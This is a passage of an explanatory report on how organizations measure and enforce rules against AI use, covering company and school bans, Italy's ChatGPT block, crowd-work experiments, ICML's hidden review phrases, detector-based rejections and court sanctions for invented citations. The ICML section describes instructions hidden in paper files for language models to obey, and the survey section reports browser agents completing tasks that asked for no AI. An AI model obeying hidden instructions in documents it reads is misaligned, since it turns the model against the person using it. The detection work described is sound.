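An agency that can estimate how often its staff break a rule can also find out whether an attempt to enforce it worked. Many organizations have tried to prevent AI use by banning tools, blocking websites, making AI awkward to use or asking people not to use it. Few have published any measure of the results.

### Four questions for judging enforcement

Suppose the agency blocks public chatbots on its office computers. In the month before the block, 5,000 staff opened one, and in the month after it the logs show no visits. The director can't conclude that staff have stopped putting client records into chatbots, because they may be doing it on their phones. Four questions help to judge a block, or any other form of enforcement:

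- Did violations fall by a measured amount? The agency needs the same measure before and after, and it has to be one that the block doesn't distort. Visits to a blocked website fall whatever staff do elsewhere.
- Did the effect last? People may need a few days to find a way around a block, or a few months to forget a warning.
- Whom did it catch wrongly? This includes people who lose a tool they were using properly, as well as anyone the agency accuses by mistake.
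- What did it cost in work quality or hidden use? Staff may do worse work without the tool, or keep using it where nobody can see.

### What became of the company bans

Samsung announced its ban in a memo to staff on 1 May 2023. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes the reported leaks behind it. One employee pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to fix a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get minutes. Samsung warned that breaking its security policies could lead to dismissal. It soon clarified that the ban was temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarizing documents.

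Three years later, Samsung reversed course. The division that makes its phones and home appliances let staff use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from 12 June 2026, according to Inven Global's *Samsung Electronics Officially Approves Use of External Generative AI Tools*. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that the division's staff worldwide and all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea would get Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the business version of ChatGPT.

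Samsung may have lifted the ban because the risk had fallen, rather than because the ban had failed. In 2023 OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT, whereas the business version protects data and lets companies control who has access. None of these accounts gives the number of leaks before and after May 2023, so nobody outside the company can say whether the ban stopped them.

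Other large companies also became more open to AI. Amazon was warning staff by January 2023 not to give chatbots confidential information, and it later pushed its developers to use AI every week. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023 and began giving staff an internal assistant the following year. These histories suggest that a general ban is a temporary measure until a company has something better to offer. Neither they nor the Melbourne survey's comparison of employers with and without bans can establish how many people obeyed.

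### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Researchers have studied the 2023 block on ChatGPT in Italy in much more detail. ChatGPT was unavailable there from 31 March to 28 April, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. The authority's order applied only to OpenAI, so people in Italy who got around the block broke no rule. The episode is therefore a test of a technical block without any threat of punishment for users.

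*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a finished version of some software on a given day was normally about 2.4%, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points for two working days. The study's other measures of activity didn't change significantly. People often quote the study as finding that Italian programmers' output fell by half, but that figure refers only to the chance of publishing finished software.

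Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain, and compares the four working days before the block with the four after it. It found no significant overall change in output. Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the block. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these programmers down.

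Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that output in Italy fell 6.4% relative to the other two countries during the block. Among the quarter of users who had joined most recently, it fell 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after the block ended.

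The length of the studies can't fully explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues attribute it to length because a few days may be too short to reveal a loss, but their own largest weekly drop, about 8%, came in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The two teams also measured output differently. One counted contributions, while the other recorded only whether a programmer had made any that day. How much the block reduced programmers' output therefore remains uncertain, even with tens of thousands of people in the data.

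The evidence of workarounds is more consistent. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches for VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index. Over that week, about 9% more Italians than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues looked at the first week alone to check whether VPNs had distorted their results, because they thought few people would have one that early. The jump in searches suggests that many Italians got one sooner, so the 6.4% may understate the effect of losing ChatGPT.

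Bolici, Varone and Diana (*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, 2024) found users of X helping each other get around Italy's block on ChatGPT. The 15,005 posts they studied can't show how common this was, because they selected posts by keyword, and one of the keywords was "VPN". PizzaGPT, an Italian substitute, was also among the fastest-growing searches related to ChatGPT.

None of these studies counted how many Italians stopped using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their own machines, so people probably got around the block mostly on private devices. An employer that blocks a chatbot on the office network should expect its staff to switch to private devices too. They won't need a VPN, because the chatbot still works on their phones.

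### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, New York City barred nearly 600,000 public school students, about two-thirds of the total, from using generative AI. Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, describes a one-year "pause" through eighth grade, with limited use in high schools for subjects such as AI literacy. Assistive technology for students with disabilities and for those learning English is exempt. Los Angeles, the second-largest US district, also restricted student use, as Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

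The bans are three months old, too new for a good study of their effects. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), it was still unclear which tools the ban covered days before classes began, so two schools could have counted violations differently in the first week.

A school can also restrict AI much more easily in a supervised classroom than during homework. If students had mostly used chatbots at home, the ban could remove AI from lessons but leave most of its use unchanged. To find out, the city would need anonymous student surveys from before and after the ban, covering AI use both in class and at home. It could compare them with surveys from similar districts without a ban, since student AI use may be changing everywhere.

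New York's narrower rules for teachers let them use approved tools to plan lessons or translate materials, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour, counsel students in crisis or write special education plans, according to Taitt's *No AI until high school*. These limits burden teachers less than a complete ban would, but they are no easier to check, because a teacher who grades an essay with a chatbot at home leaves no record on the school's network.

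### An experiment with nine conditions

Companies and governments seldom restrict AI for a random half of their people, so it is hard to isolate the effect of their bans. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized comparison on Prolific in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They first asked 168 workers to summarize medical abstracts, without mentioning AI, and estimated that a language model had produced about a third of the summaries.

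On 23 July 2023 the researchers gave the same task to 720 other workers, divided at random among nine conditions. A third of the workers received no request about AI. Another third received an indirect request to summarize the text in their own words. The rest received a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. Within each group, some workers saw an ordinary page, some saw the abstract as an image, and some saw a page that disabled copying and pasting.

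The researchers estimated AI use with a classifier trained on summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and on summaries from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They then averaged the probabilities it assigned to the new summaries.

| Request | No obstacle | Text as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

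Each group had only about 80 people, so the drop from 27.6% to 24.0% could easily be due to chance. The evidence across all nine groups is stronger. The direct request and both obstacles each reduced AI use significantly, while the indirect request had little or no effect. But with the direct request and an image combined, AI use was still 15.9%, about 58% of the original 27.6%.

Afterwards the researchers asked the workers whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. With no restriction, 15.8% said yes. With the direct request alone, 3.0% did, although the classifier's estimate had barely changed. The request seems to have changed what people admitted much more than what they did. An employer relying on these answers would have believed that the request had cut AI use by four-fifths.

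The researchers also looked for two signs that a worker had almost certainly used AI: finishing faster than a person could read the abstract and type the summary, and pasting in text with the extra blank lines that ChatGPT's website added to copied answers. They found 31 workers who showed at least one sign, 11 of whom admitted using AI. Nobody who had both the direct request and the disabled copy and paste showed either sign, but that is partly because people who can't paste don't leave the blank lines, so an obstacle can hide some violations as well as prevent others.

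The measures lowered the quality of the summaries. Summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the abstracts' essential terms, compared with 31% for those it attributed to people. Among the summaries attributed to people, the direct request reduced this share by a further 6.2%. Whether this matters depends on the summaries' purpose. The AI summaries were also much more alike, which would ruin a study of how people summarize but might suit an agency that wants uniform letters.

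The experiment's 27.6% figure comes from a task that AI does easily and people find tedious. In the chat histories donated by Prolific workers, who mostly did other kinds of studies, AI use affected about 1% of submissions. In studies like those, an obstacle would inconvenience nearly everyone and prevent very little AI use.

### Why the image obstacle has aged

In July 2023, a worker who saw the abstract as an image usually had to retype it before a chatbot could summarize it, which takes five minutes for a 400-word text at 80 words a minute. Chatbots now read images, so a screenshot takes a few seconds. Veselovsky and colleagues had already noticed this by the time they published, and they added that some tools let people call up a model by selecting text, which gets around a ban on copying.

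Presenting text as an image still hinders people who never meant to use AI. A screen reader generally can't read text in an image unless the page also supplies it in another form, so a blind employee might need a chatbot to read a document that was made into an image to keep it out of chatbots. An organization that added such an obstacle in 2023 should check whether it still hinders anyone else.

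### A 2026 study of surveys

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested similar measures on a survey about drones and privacy. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 people in five groups of about 50, three on Prolific and two on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Their software recorded copying, pasting and typing. They suspected AI use if someone copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI.

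On Prolific, four of the 50 people in the baseline group (8%) met that test. In another group of 50, the researchers asked participants to agree to complete the survey without AI, and none met it. The difference was not statistically significant. If the request had no effect, and four of the 100 people used AI anyway, there would be about a 12% chance that all four landed in the same group. With so few AI users and groups of 50, even a request that stopped all AI use could not have produced a statistically significant difference.

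Suspected AI use was much more common on Mechanical Turk, at 83.7% of the baseline group. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group there, the figure was at least 27.5%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the usual signs of AI use depend on pasting, so the researchers had to judge the second group's answers by other clues.

Blocking paste didn't make the answers more useful. Of the people who couldn't paste, 29.4% gave poor answers, such as a bare "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data. 13.7% of responses had no record of typing, which suggests that those people had switched off or altered the page's code. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled because disabling it made the data worse. They suspect that the restriction would work better on other platforms, where more people intend to answer properly.

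In February 2026 they also tested three AI agents that operate a web browser. Each agent tried each version of the survey 30 times.

| Agent | Ordinary survey completed | Survey asking for no AI completed | Survey with copy and paste disabled completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Perplexity | 21 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

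Disabling copy and paste stopped Perplexity's agent, which enters text by pasting, but did not affect Claude's, which doesn't. The written request reduced completions by both agents. A sentence on a form may therefore be more effective against today's agents than a technical obstacle, and it is easy to add. Xu and Malkin caution that they gave the agents short, simple instructions, and that a determined user could write more detailed ones.

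### Which rules suit restriction

Restricting access works best when people can't break the rule without going through a system the organization controls, and when most people lose little by obeying. A rule against sending certain data outside the organization can meet both conditions. A general ban on AI meets neither, because people can use their own devices and many find the tools useful.

If the agency blocked public chatbots on office computers to enforce its client records rule, all 5,000 staff who open one would lose access, although only 1,400 of them enter client data. The block would also miss the 2,600 violators whose uploads don't appear in the logs, many of whom use their phones.

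The agency could instead let staff open the chatbots and have its data loss prevention tool block any text or file that looks like a client record. That would affect the same 1,400 violators and leave the other 3,600 staff alone. When the tool blocks an upload, it could show a message directing the person to the approved assistant, where client records are allowed. Some staff would lose a few minutes when the tool mistook a training case for a real one, but that is a much smaller error than accusing them of a violation. The tool would still miss records with no fixed format.

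The logs might make even the narrow block look more effective than it is. If all 1,400 people stopped, the number of violators would fall from 4,000 to 2,600, or from 20% of staff to 13%. If half of them moved to their phones instead, the number would fall only to 3,300, or 16.5%. The tool would record no successful uploads in either case.

Restricting access works less well for other kinds of rules. An agency can't block a failure to declare an AI-drafted letter, and software can't intercept a check that a caseworker skips. A ban can still make sense for a short, supervised task such as an exam, where the organization controls the room and the computer.

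The restrictions studied in Italy and among online workers were much broader than a block on data, so the case for the narrower block rests more on reasoning than on trials. The agency could run its own trial by switching the block on in a randomly chosen half of its offices and surveying staff in both halves by randomized response a few months later. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 6 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a fall to 16.5% from no fall. With 10,000, it would be about 2.7 points.

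## Check afterwards and punish

Where an employer can't block a tool, or doesn't want to, it can check what staff did and punish those who broke the rule. The threat of punishment works only if it matters more to staff than what they gain by breaking the rule.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

In a 1968 paper on crime, the economist Gary Becker introduced a model in which people break a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

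Suppose an unapproved chatbot saves a worker two hours a week. At $40 an hour over 48 weeks, that is worth $3,840 a year. If the penalty would cost the worker $10,000, it outweighs the gain only when the yearly chance of punishment is above:

3,840 / 10,000 = 38%

Random audits rarely catch violators often enough to deter them, even when they check enough tasks to measure the violation rate. Suppose the worker puts client records into the chatbot twice a week, or 96 times a year, and the agency's auditors check 299 of its 800,000 tasks each month. Their chance of picking at least one of the 96 violations in a year is about 3.5%, so the penalty would have to exceed about $109,000 to deter the worker. For a $10,000 penalty to be enough, the auditors would have to check about 4,000 tasks a month and recognize every violation they saw.

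The agency's data loss alerts catch far more people. In one month they flagged 1,400 of the 4,000 violators, or 35%. The worker gains $320 a month, so if the chance of an alert is 35%, a penalty worth about $900 per alert would roughly offset that gain (320 / 0.35). But staff who use AI only on their phones face almost no risk from the alerts, whatever the penalty.

The model leaves a lot out. The time saved is a gain only if managers don't fill it with more cases, and some people obey rules they could safely break. People also act on the risk they perceive, so the 35% won't deter staff who don't know that the alerts exist.

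### Certainty, speed and fairness

In Becker's formula, doubling the penalty deters people as much as doubling the chance of punishment, and it is cheaper because checking costs money. But Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of crime research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. The workplace surveys by D'Arcy and colleagues and by Herath and Rao had conflicting results on this.

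Evidence on the speed of punishment is mixed. Judges in Hawaii's HOPE programme almost immediately jailed people on probation for a few days each time they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. In a 2009 evaluation, police arrested 21% of participants for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of others on probation. A later trial of the approach in four other places, with about 1,500 people, found no such improvement overall. A quick response probably still helps an employer, because people remember what they did.

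In a 2005 study, Tom Tyler and Steven Blader found that employees followed workplace rules mainly because they thought the rules were legitimate and matched their own values, and less because they expected rewards or punishments.

A small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended. One interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about being late and now felt they were paying for a service. An agency that charged staff a token amount for each undeclared letter might get the same response.

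### The hidden phrases at ICML

ICML 2026 punished more people for breaking an AI rule than almost any other organization that has published its figures. It had also left them little excuse, because reviewers could say beforehand whether they wanted to work under Policy A, which banned language models, or Policy B, which allowed some uses. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said either would do. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the conference's organizers, nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under the ban.

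ICML put instructions in the file of every submitted paper that a language model would see but a human reader wouldn't. The instructions were to include two phrases in the review. The organizers had drawn these at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. If both phrases turned up in a review by someone under Policy A, a person inspected the review before ICML took any action.

ICML deleted the 795 reviews that the check caught. Of the 506 people responsible, 51 had the phrases in more than half of their reviews. ICML deleted all the reviews by those 51 people and removed the 51 from the reviewer pool.

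ICML imposed the heavier penalty on the reviewers' own papers. It had explained before the conference that authors must nominate a qualified "reciprocal" reviewer for each submission, in return for the reviews they receive. ICML rejected the 497 papers whose reciprocal reviewers had broken the rule, whatever the papers' quality. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also allows the conference to reject every paper on which an offender is an author, and to give offenders' names to other conferences and journals that ask.

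Enforcement also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Papers lost reviews and needed new reviewers, and the organizers expected some people whose papers they had rejected to stop responding. Many of the 497 papers presumably had co-authors who had never seen the offending review.

### Why false accusations were unlikely

AI-text detectors judge style, so they can repeatedly and wrongly flag a person who writes like a chatbot. The ICML method doesn't depend on style. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method, points out that the organizers pick the phrases at random, independently of what the reviewer writes. An honest review may contain many phrases from the list, but the reviewer has no way of favouring the ones the organizers picked.

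Suppose an honest review contains ten of the 170,000 phrases. Those ten make 45 of the roughly 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance that they include the pair ICML drew for that paper is about 1 in 320 million. Across 40,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false match is about 1 in 8,000. Agarwal and colleagues give a similar figure, 1 in 10,000, for all the Policy A reviews together. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 400 of the same 40,000 reviews.

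That figure covers only coincidence. A screen reader might read the hidden line aloud, and a blind reviewer could take it for a genuine request from the conference. ICML's manual inspection was meant to rule out reviews that merely mentioned the hidden text, but the inspectors might not have recognized this case. The organizers' announcement does not describe an appeal process, although they thanked reviewers who had written to accept responsibility.

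### Why 795 isn't a compliance rate

The count of 795 is a minimum. The organizers say the check may catch only the most careless violations, in which a reviewer gives the whole paper to a language model and copies out its answer, but Policy A banned every other use too. The check can also miss careless violations, because the models the organizers tested didn't always follow the hidden instructions, although most did so over 80% of the time.

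ICML also hasn't published the number of reviews under Policy A, which is needed to calculate the violation rate. If they made up half of all reviews, the check found violations in about 2% of them. The true rate depends on how many violations the check missed, which nobody knows. If it caught one in four, for example, the true rate would be 8%.

Comparing the 1% of all ICML reviews with a figure from ICLR, which had no ban, gives very little evidence about whether ICML's ban worked. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an analysis that found 21% of ICLR 2026's reviews were fully AI-generated. But that analysis used a style detector, which can flag reviews that a hidden phrase would miss, and ICML's Policy A reviewers were people willing to work without AI. The 2027 conference may show whether the punishment worked, if ICML measures violations in a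 comparable way both times.

### Punish the false content instead

ICLR 2026 let people use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. ICLR (2026) reported afterwards that it ran two AI detectors on all of its more than 75,000 reviews. When both classified a review as entirely AI-generated, ICLR alerted the area chair, the researcher overseeing that group of papers. The area chair treated the flag as one possible sign of poor quality, like a review being too short. Reviewers who repeatedly write low-quality reviews are removed from the pool, whether or not they used AI.

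Using two detectors cuts false flags, but probably by less than multiplying their error rates suggests. With the error rates from the agency's test, two independent detectors would both flag only one innocent letter in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But real detectors look for similar patterns, so if one wrongly flags a person's writing, the other may well do the same. ICLR was right to treat agreement between detectors as a reason to look at the review.

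For papers, ICLR concentrated on references to publications that don't exist. Software checked each reference against several databases and a web search. It produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so an area chair and then the organizers reviewed the flagged references. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected papers whose references were confirmed to be invented, and gave authors a way to appeal. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for breaches of all kinds, but did not report how many were for invented references.

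Another conference, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), rejected papers it had already accepted for 2026 after finding more than 100 that cited non-existent literature. Its organizers treated this as a violation whether a person or a model had invented the reference. The authors then had to resubmit through the normal process.

A rule against invented references is easy to check, but it catches only AI use that produces them. An author who hides extensive AI use but has sound references is unlikely to be penalized, so ICLR's disclosure rule is much harder to enforce than its rule on false content.

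### Rejection on a detector's score

The organizers of the position paper track at NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference, did punish people on the basis of a detector. They required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. They then scored 969 submissions with Pangram. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram classifies as AI-generated.

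| Score | Other evidence the organizers considered | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers in the track, or another rejected submission | 79 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
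| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could prove they had complied |

The scores depend heavily on the length of the passages the detector judges. With passages of about 300 words, 42.7% of the papers scored 90% or more, compared with 12.7% with passages of about 100 words. The organizers chose the shorter passages, which favoured the authors.

The NeurIPS organizers also tested whether Pangram would flag permitted edits. It flagged none, but they used only ten text samples, and by the reasoning used for audits, that shows only that the rate is below about 26%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* had found that Pangram flagged most human-written abstracts after AI editing. The organizers could reply that they penalize a paper only if nearly all its passages score high, which light editing is unlikely to cause. That is reasonable, but it supports asking authors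 for an explanation more than refusing an appeal.

The 123 had to produce a version history with a draft from before they used AI, and show that the AI edits had added nothing of substance. Someone who wrote a paper honestly in a program that doesn't save old versions would have trouble doing that. If an organization plans to ask for these records, it should say so before people start work.

### Courts and invented citations

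Judges began punishing false content before conferences did. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal court imposed a $5,000 penalty after lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing, notes that the case was supposed to be a warning.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Most counts of the problem come from it. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions by the end of December 2025, and Demir's *Commit or Abstain* (2026) reported 2,203 by October 2026.

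The running total exaggerates the recent growth because some of the decisions added this year are older. Demir counts 1,264 of the 2,203 decisions as from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier. The database contained only 712 at the end of 2025, so more than 200 of the additions since then were older decisions. Counting decisions by their own dates avoids this problem and still shows an upward trend. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 4 US decisions involving a lawyer from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 10 October. At that pace, 2026 will end with more than twice as many as 2025.

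So sanctions haven't stopped the problem, though they may have slowed it. Lawyers use AI much more than in 2023, and opponents and judges now look for invented cases. If AI-assisted filings tripled in a year while bad ones doubled, the rate per filing would have fallen by a third. Nobody counts AI-assisted filings, and US courts don't report sanctions centrally, a gap that the Bloomberg Law commentary *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* criticizes. These data therefore can't show whether larger penalties deter more.

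The typical penalty is small. Only 158 of the 587 US decisions involving lawyers include a dollar amount, and the median is $3,000, including orders to pay the other side's fees. Even a certain $3,000 penalty would be less than the $3,840 that the worker in the earlier example gains each year, and lawyers' time is worth more. Embarrassment and lost clients may hurt them far more than the fine. The largest amounts have risen sharply, though. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. *Who Checks the Citations* (2026) finds that courts increased their penalties because lighter ones had not deterred people.

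Fines on lawyers do nothing about most of the people in the database. Vaquill AI counts 885 US decisions about people who represented themselves. In the UK, such people account for 64 of the first 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which includes suspected cases. Many of them don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. They are unlikely to hear about a penalty imposed on a stranger, but they might see a warning on the court's filing form.

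Unlike an organization enforcing an AI use policy, a judge needn't establish which tool someone used. The database doesn't identify the tool in 466 of the 587 US decisions involving lawyers. Roughly 30 to 40 of the others name a product sold to lawyers, which a rule against public chatbots would not have covered. But checking that a cited case exists isn't enough. Demir counts 933 matters in which someone cited a real source for something it doesn't support.

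Some judges have also given opposing lawyers a reason to check citations. The ABA Journal reports that in September 2025 a California appeal court imposed a $10,000 sanction on a lawyer for invented citations, but refused to award fees to the opposing lawyers, partly because they hadn't noticed the inventions. If lawyers expect to lose fees by missing a fake citation, the chance of detection rises without the court doing any checking.

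### Law firms that had a policy

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a New York bankruptcy court for a motion with inaccurate citations, some of which AI had invented. The opposing firm was the first to find the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell told the judge that it had comprehensive AI policies and training, which "were not followed", according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review also missed the errors.

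Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a brief in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* that contained invented quotations attributed to real cases. The lawyer who signed it chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of an AI search tool that the firm hadn't approved for general use. Since July 2025, the firm had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training, so lack of awareness can't explain the violation. The lawyer had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without checking it personally.

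The judge spared the firm because of its policy and training, and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. That gives firms more reason to write policies and train people than to find out whether anyone follows the policy. A firm could satisfy a court this way without improving its briefs. A court could instead ask for evidence that the firm checks a sample of its filings.

How lawyers respond after someone finds the error also affects the penalty. Vaquill AI describes a February 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court said it would probably have imposed less than $2,500 if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In June another court suspended two lawyers for six months and said early disclosure might have led to lighter sanctions. An employer can copy this by treating promptly reported errors much more leniently than hidden ones, because otherwise someone who has pasted a client's file into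 the wrong chatbot is safest telling nobody.

### Billions in fines for unapproved messaging

The most expensive campaign against unapproved workplace technology was over bankers arranging deals on WhatsApp and by personal text message. US law requires financial firms to keep records of their business communications, and the bankers' employers didn't record these messages.

In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In September 2022 a group of Wall Street's largest firms agreed to pay the two regulators more than $1.8 billion. Further settlements followed until January 2025, by which time more than 100 firms had paid the SEC over $2 billion. Including the CFTC's penalties, the total exceeded $3 billion.

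These fines were small compared with the firms' profits. JPMorgan's $200 million was about 0.4% of its 2021 profit of about $48 billion. Still, the fines led firms to rewrite policies, discipline staff and hire the outside compliance consultants that the settlements required. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that Morgan Stanley had charged individual employees between a few thousand dollars and more than $1 million, depending on factors such as their seniority and how many messages they had sent.

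It is much harder to tell whether bankers stopped breaking the messaging rules. The later settlements mostly concerned messages from years before, so they don't show that the early fines failed, and a pause in new settlements wouldn't show that the fines worked. The consultants' reports aren't public. The best later evidence comes from the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority reviewed 11 wholesale banks in 2025. The banks had identified fewer than 200 breaches of their own messaging policies in a year, about four in ten of them by directors or more senior staff. That number is tiny for institutions of that size, which could mean that few people still break the rules or that the banks catch few of those who do.

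Heavy outside fines can make an organization take a rule seriously. But the agency shouldn't assume that they also change what staff do on their own phones, because after three years and $3 billion of penalties, there is no public before-and-after measure of that.

### Before punishing anyone

A false accusation harms the person accused and makes colleagues less willing to cooperate with the next check. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written students' essays and withheld grades based on its answers, although ChatGPT can't reliably identify its own writing. The university later cleared several of the students.

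The agency's own detector would be far better than that, but about one in ten of its flags would still be wrong. The agency therefore needs other evidence, such as a matching draft in the assistant's logs, before it accuses a caseworker. The caseworker should see that evidence and have a chance to explain it, and someone other than the manager who raised the case should hear any appeal. These steps take time, so the agency can handle only a limited number of cases properly. With 1,400 staff flagged each month for client records, it could send each of them a private message the same day and keep formal discipline for those who continue or lie about it.

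The same penalty can also affect people very unevenly. At ICML, the 108 flagged reviewers who weren't reciprocal reviewers lost no paper, although they had done the same thing as the other 398. Sometimes the penalty falls on someone other than the person who broke the rule. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports that a judge entered default judgment against a New York lawyer's client after the lawyer repeatedly filed false AI-generated citations.

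Rank makes the unevenness worse. A flat $10,000 penalty might deter the worker on $40 an hour, but someone on $120 an hour gains $11,520 from the same two hours a week, which is more than the penalty. Senior staff are also better placed to blame their subordinates. In the Delaware case, the lawyer's first letter to the court blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check, but the judge held the person who had signed the brief responsible.

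The agency could apply the same principle by making whoever sends or approves a letter answerable for it. It should also compare the job grades of the people it disciplines with those of the people its anonymous surveys suggest are breaking the rule. If a third of the violators are managers but nearly everyone disciplined is a junior caseworker, staff will notice, and the evidence on fairness suggests they will take the rule less seriously.

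## Supply approved tools and change the work

Giving staff a good approved tool may well reduce unapproved use, but the evidence is weaker than the popularity of this advice suggests. The agency already has an assistant approved for client records, yet 4,000 of its staff put client records into some other tool in a month.

### What happens after an organization approves a tool

Few organizations have measured unapproved AI use before and after introducing an approved tool. Governments that tried out AI assistants mostly measured other things, such as time saved. In late 2024, for example, the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, and its headline result was their own estimate that they saved 26 minutes a day. That estimate doesn't show whether they stopped using other chatbots.

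The most useful comparison over time comes from Netskope, which sells software that inspects companies' internet traffic. It reports how employees who use generative AI sign in to it. The data run from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie.

| Type of account | Share of AI users a year earlier | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 78% | 47% |
| Managed by the employer | 25% | 62% |
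| Both (also counted in the rows above) | 4% | 9% |

The share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, but the number of AI users in the average organization tripled over the same year. An organization that grew from 100 AI users to 300 would have gone from 78 people on personal accounts to 141, so the number of people on personal accounts probably rose by about 80%. If most of the new users started on the employer's accounts, the share could have fallen without anyone giving up a personal account.

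Data violations followed a similar trend. Detected incidents doubled while users tripled, so incidents per user fell by a third, but twice as much sensitive material left the organization. Netskope also reports that half of organizations have no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps, so their software would miss most incidents.

Netskope's figures also can't show that approved tools caused the shift. Ninety percent of the organizations blocked at least one AI app during the period, and Netskope's software detects little of what people do on their own phones. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026) reports a newer figure from Akamai, another security company, that nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts. Akamai counted conversations and Netskope counted people, so the two figures don't show whether the decline has continued.

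Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also found that approved tools didn't fully displace public ones in Australian infrastructure organizations. Many of the organizations had introduced Microsoft Copilot to draw people away from public chatbots, and one leader expected that "by giving people a common tool, they'll use shadow AI less". Only one of the 27 organizations reported no shadow AI, and its leader attributed this to blocking unapproved tools early. The blocking may have worked, or staff may have moved to devices the organization can't see.

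### Why people with an approved tool still use others

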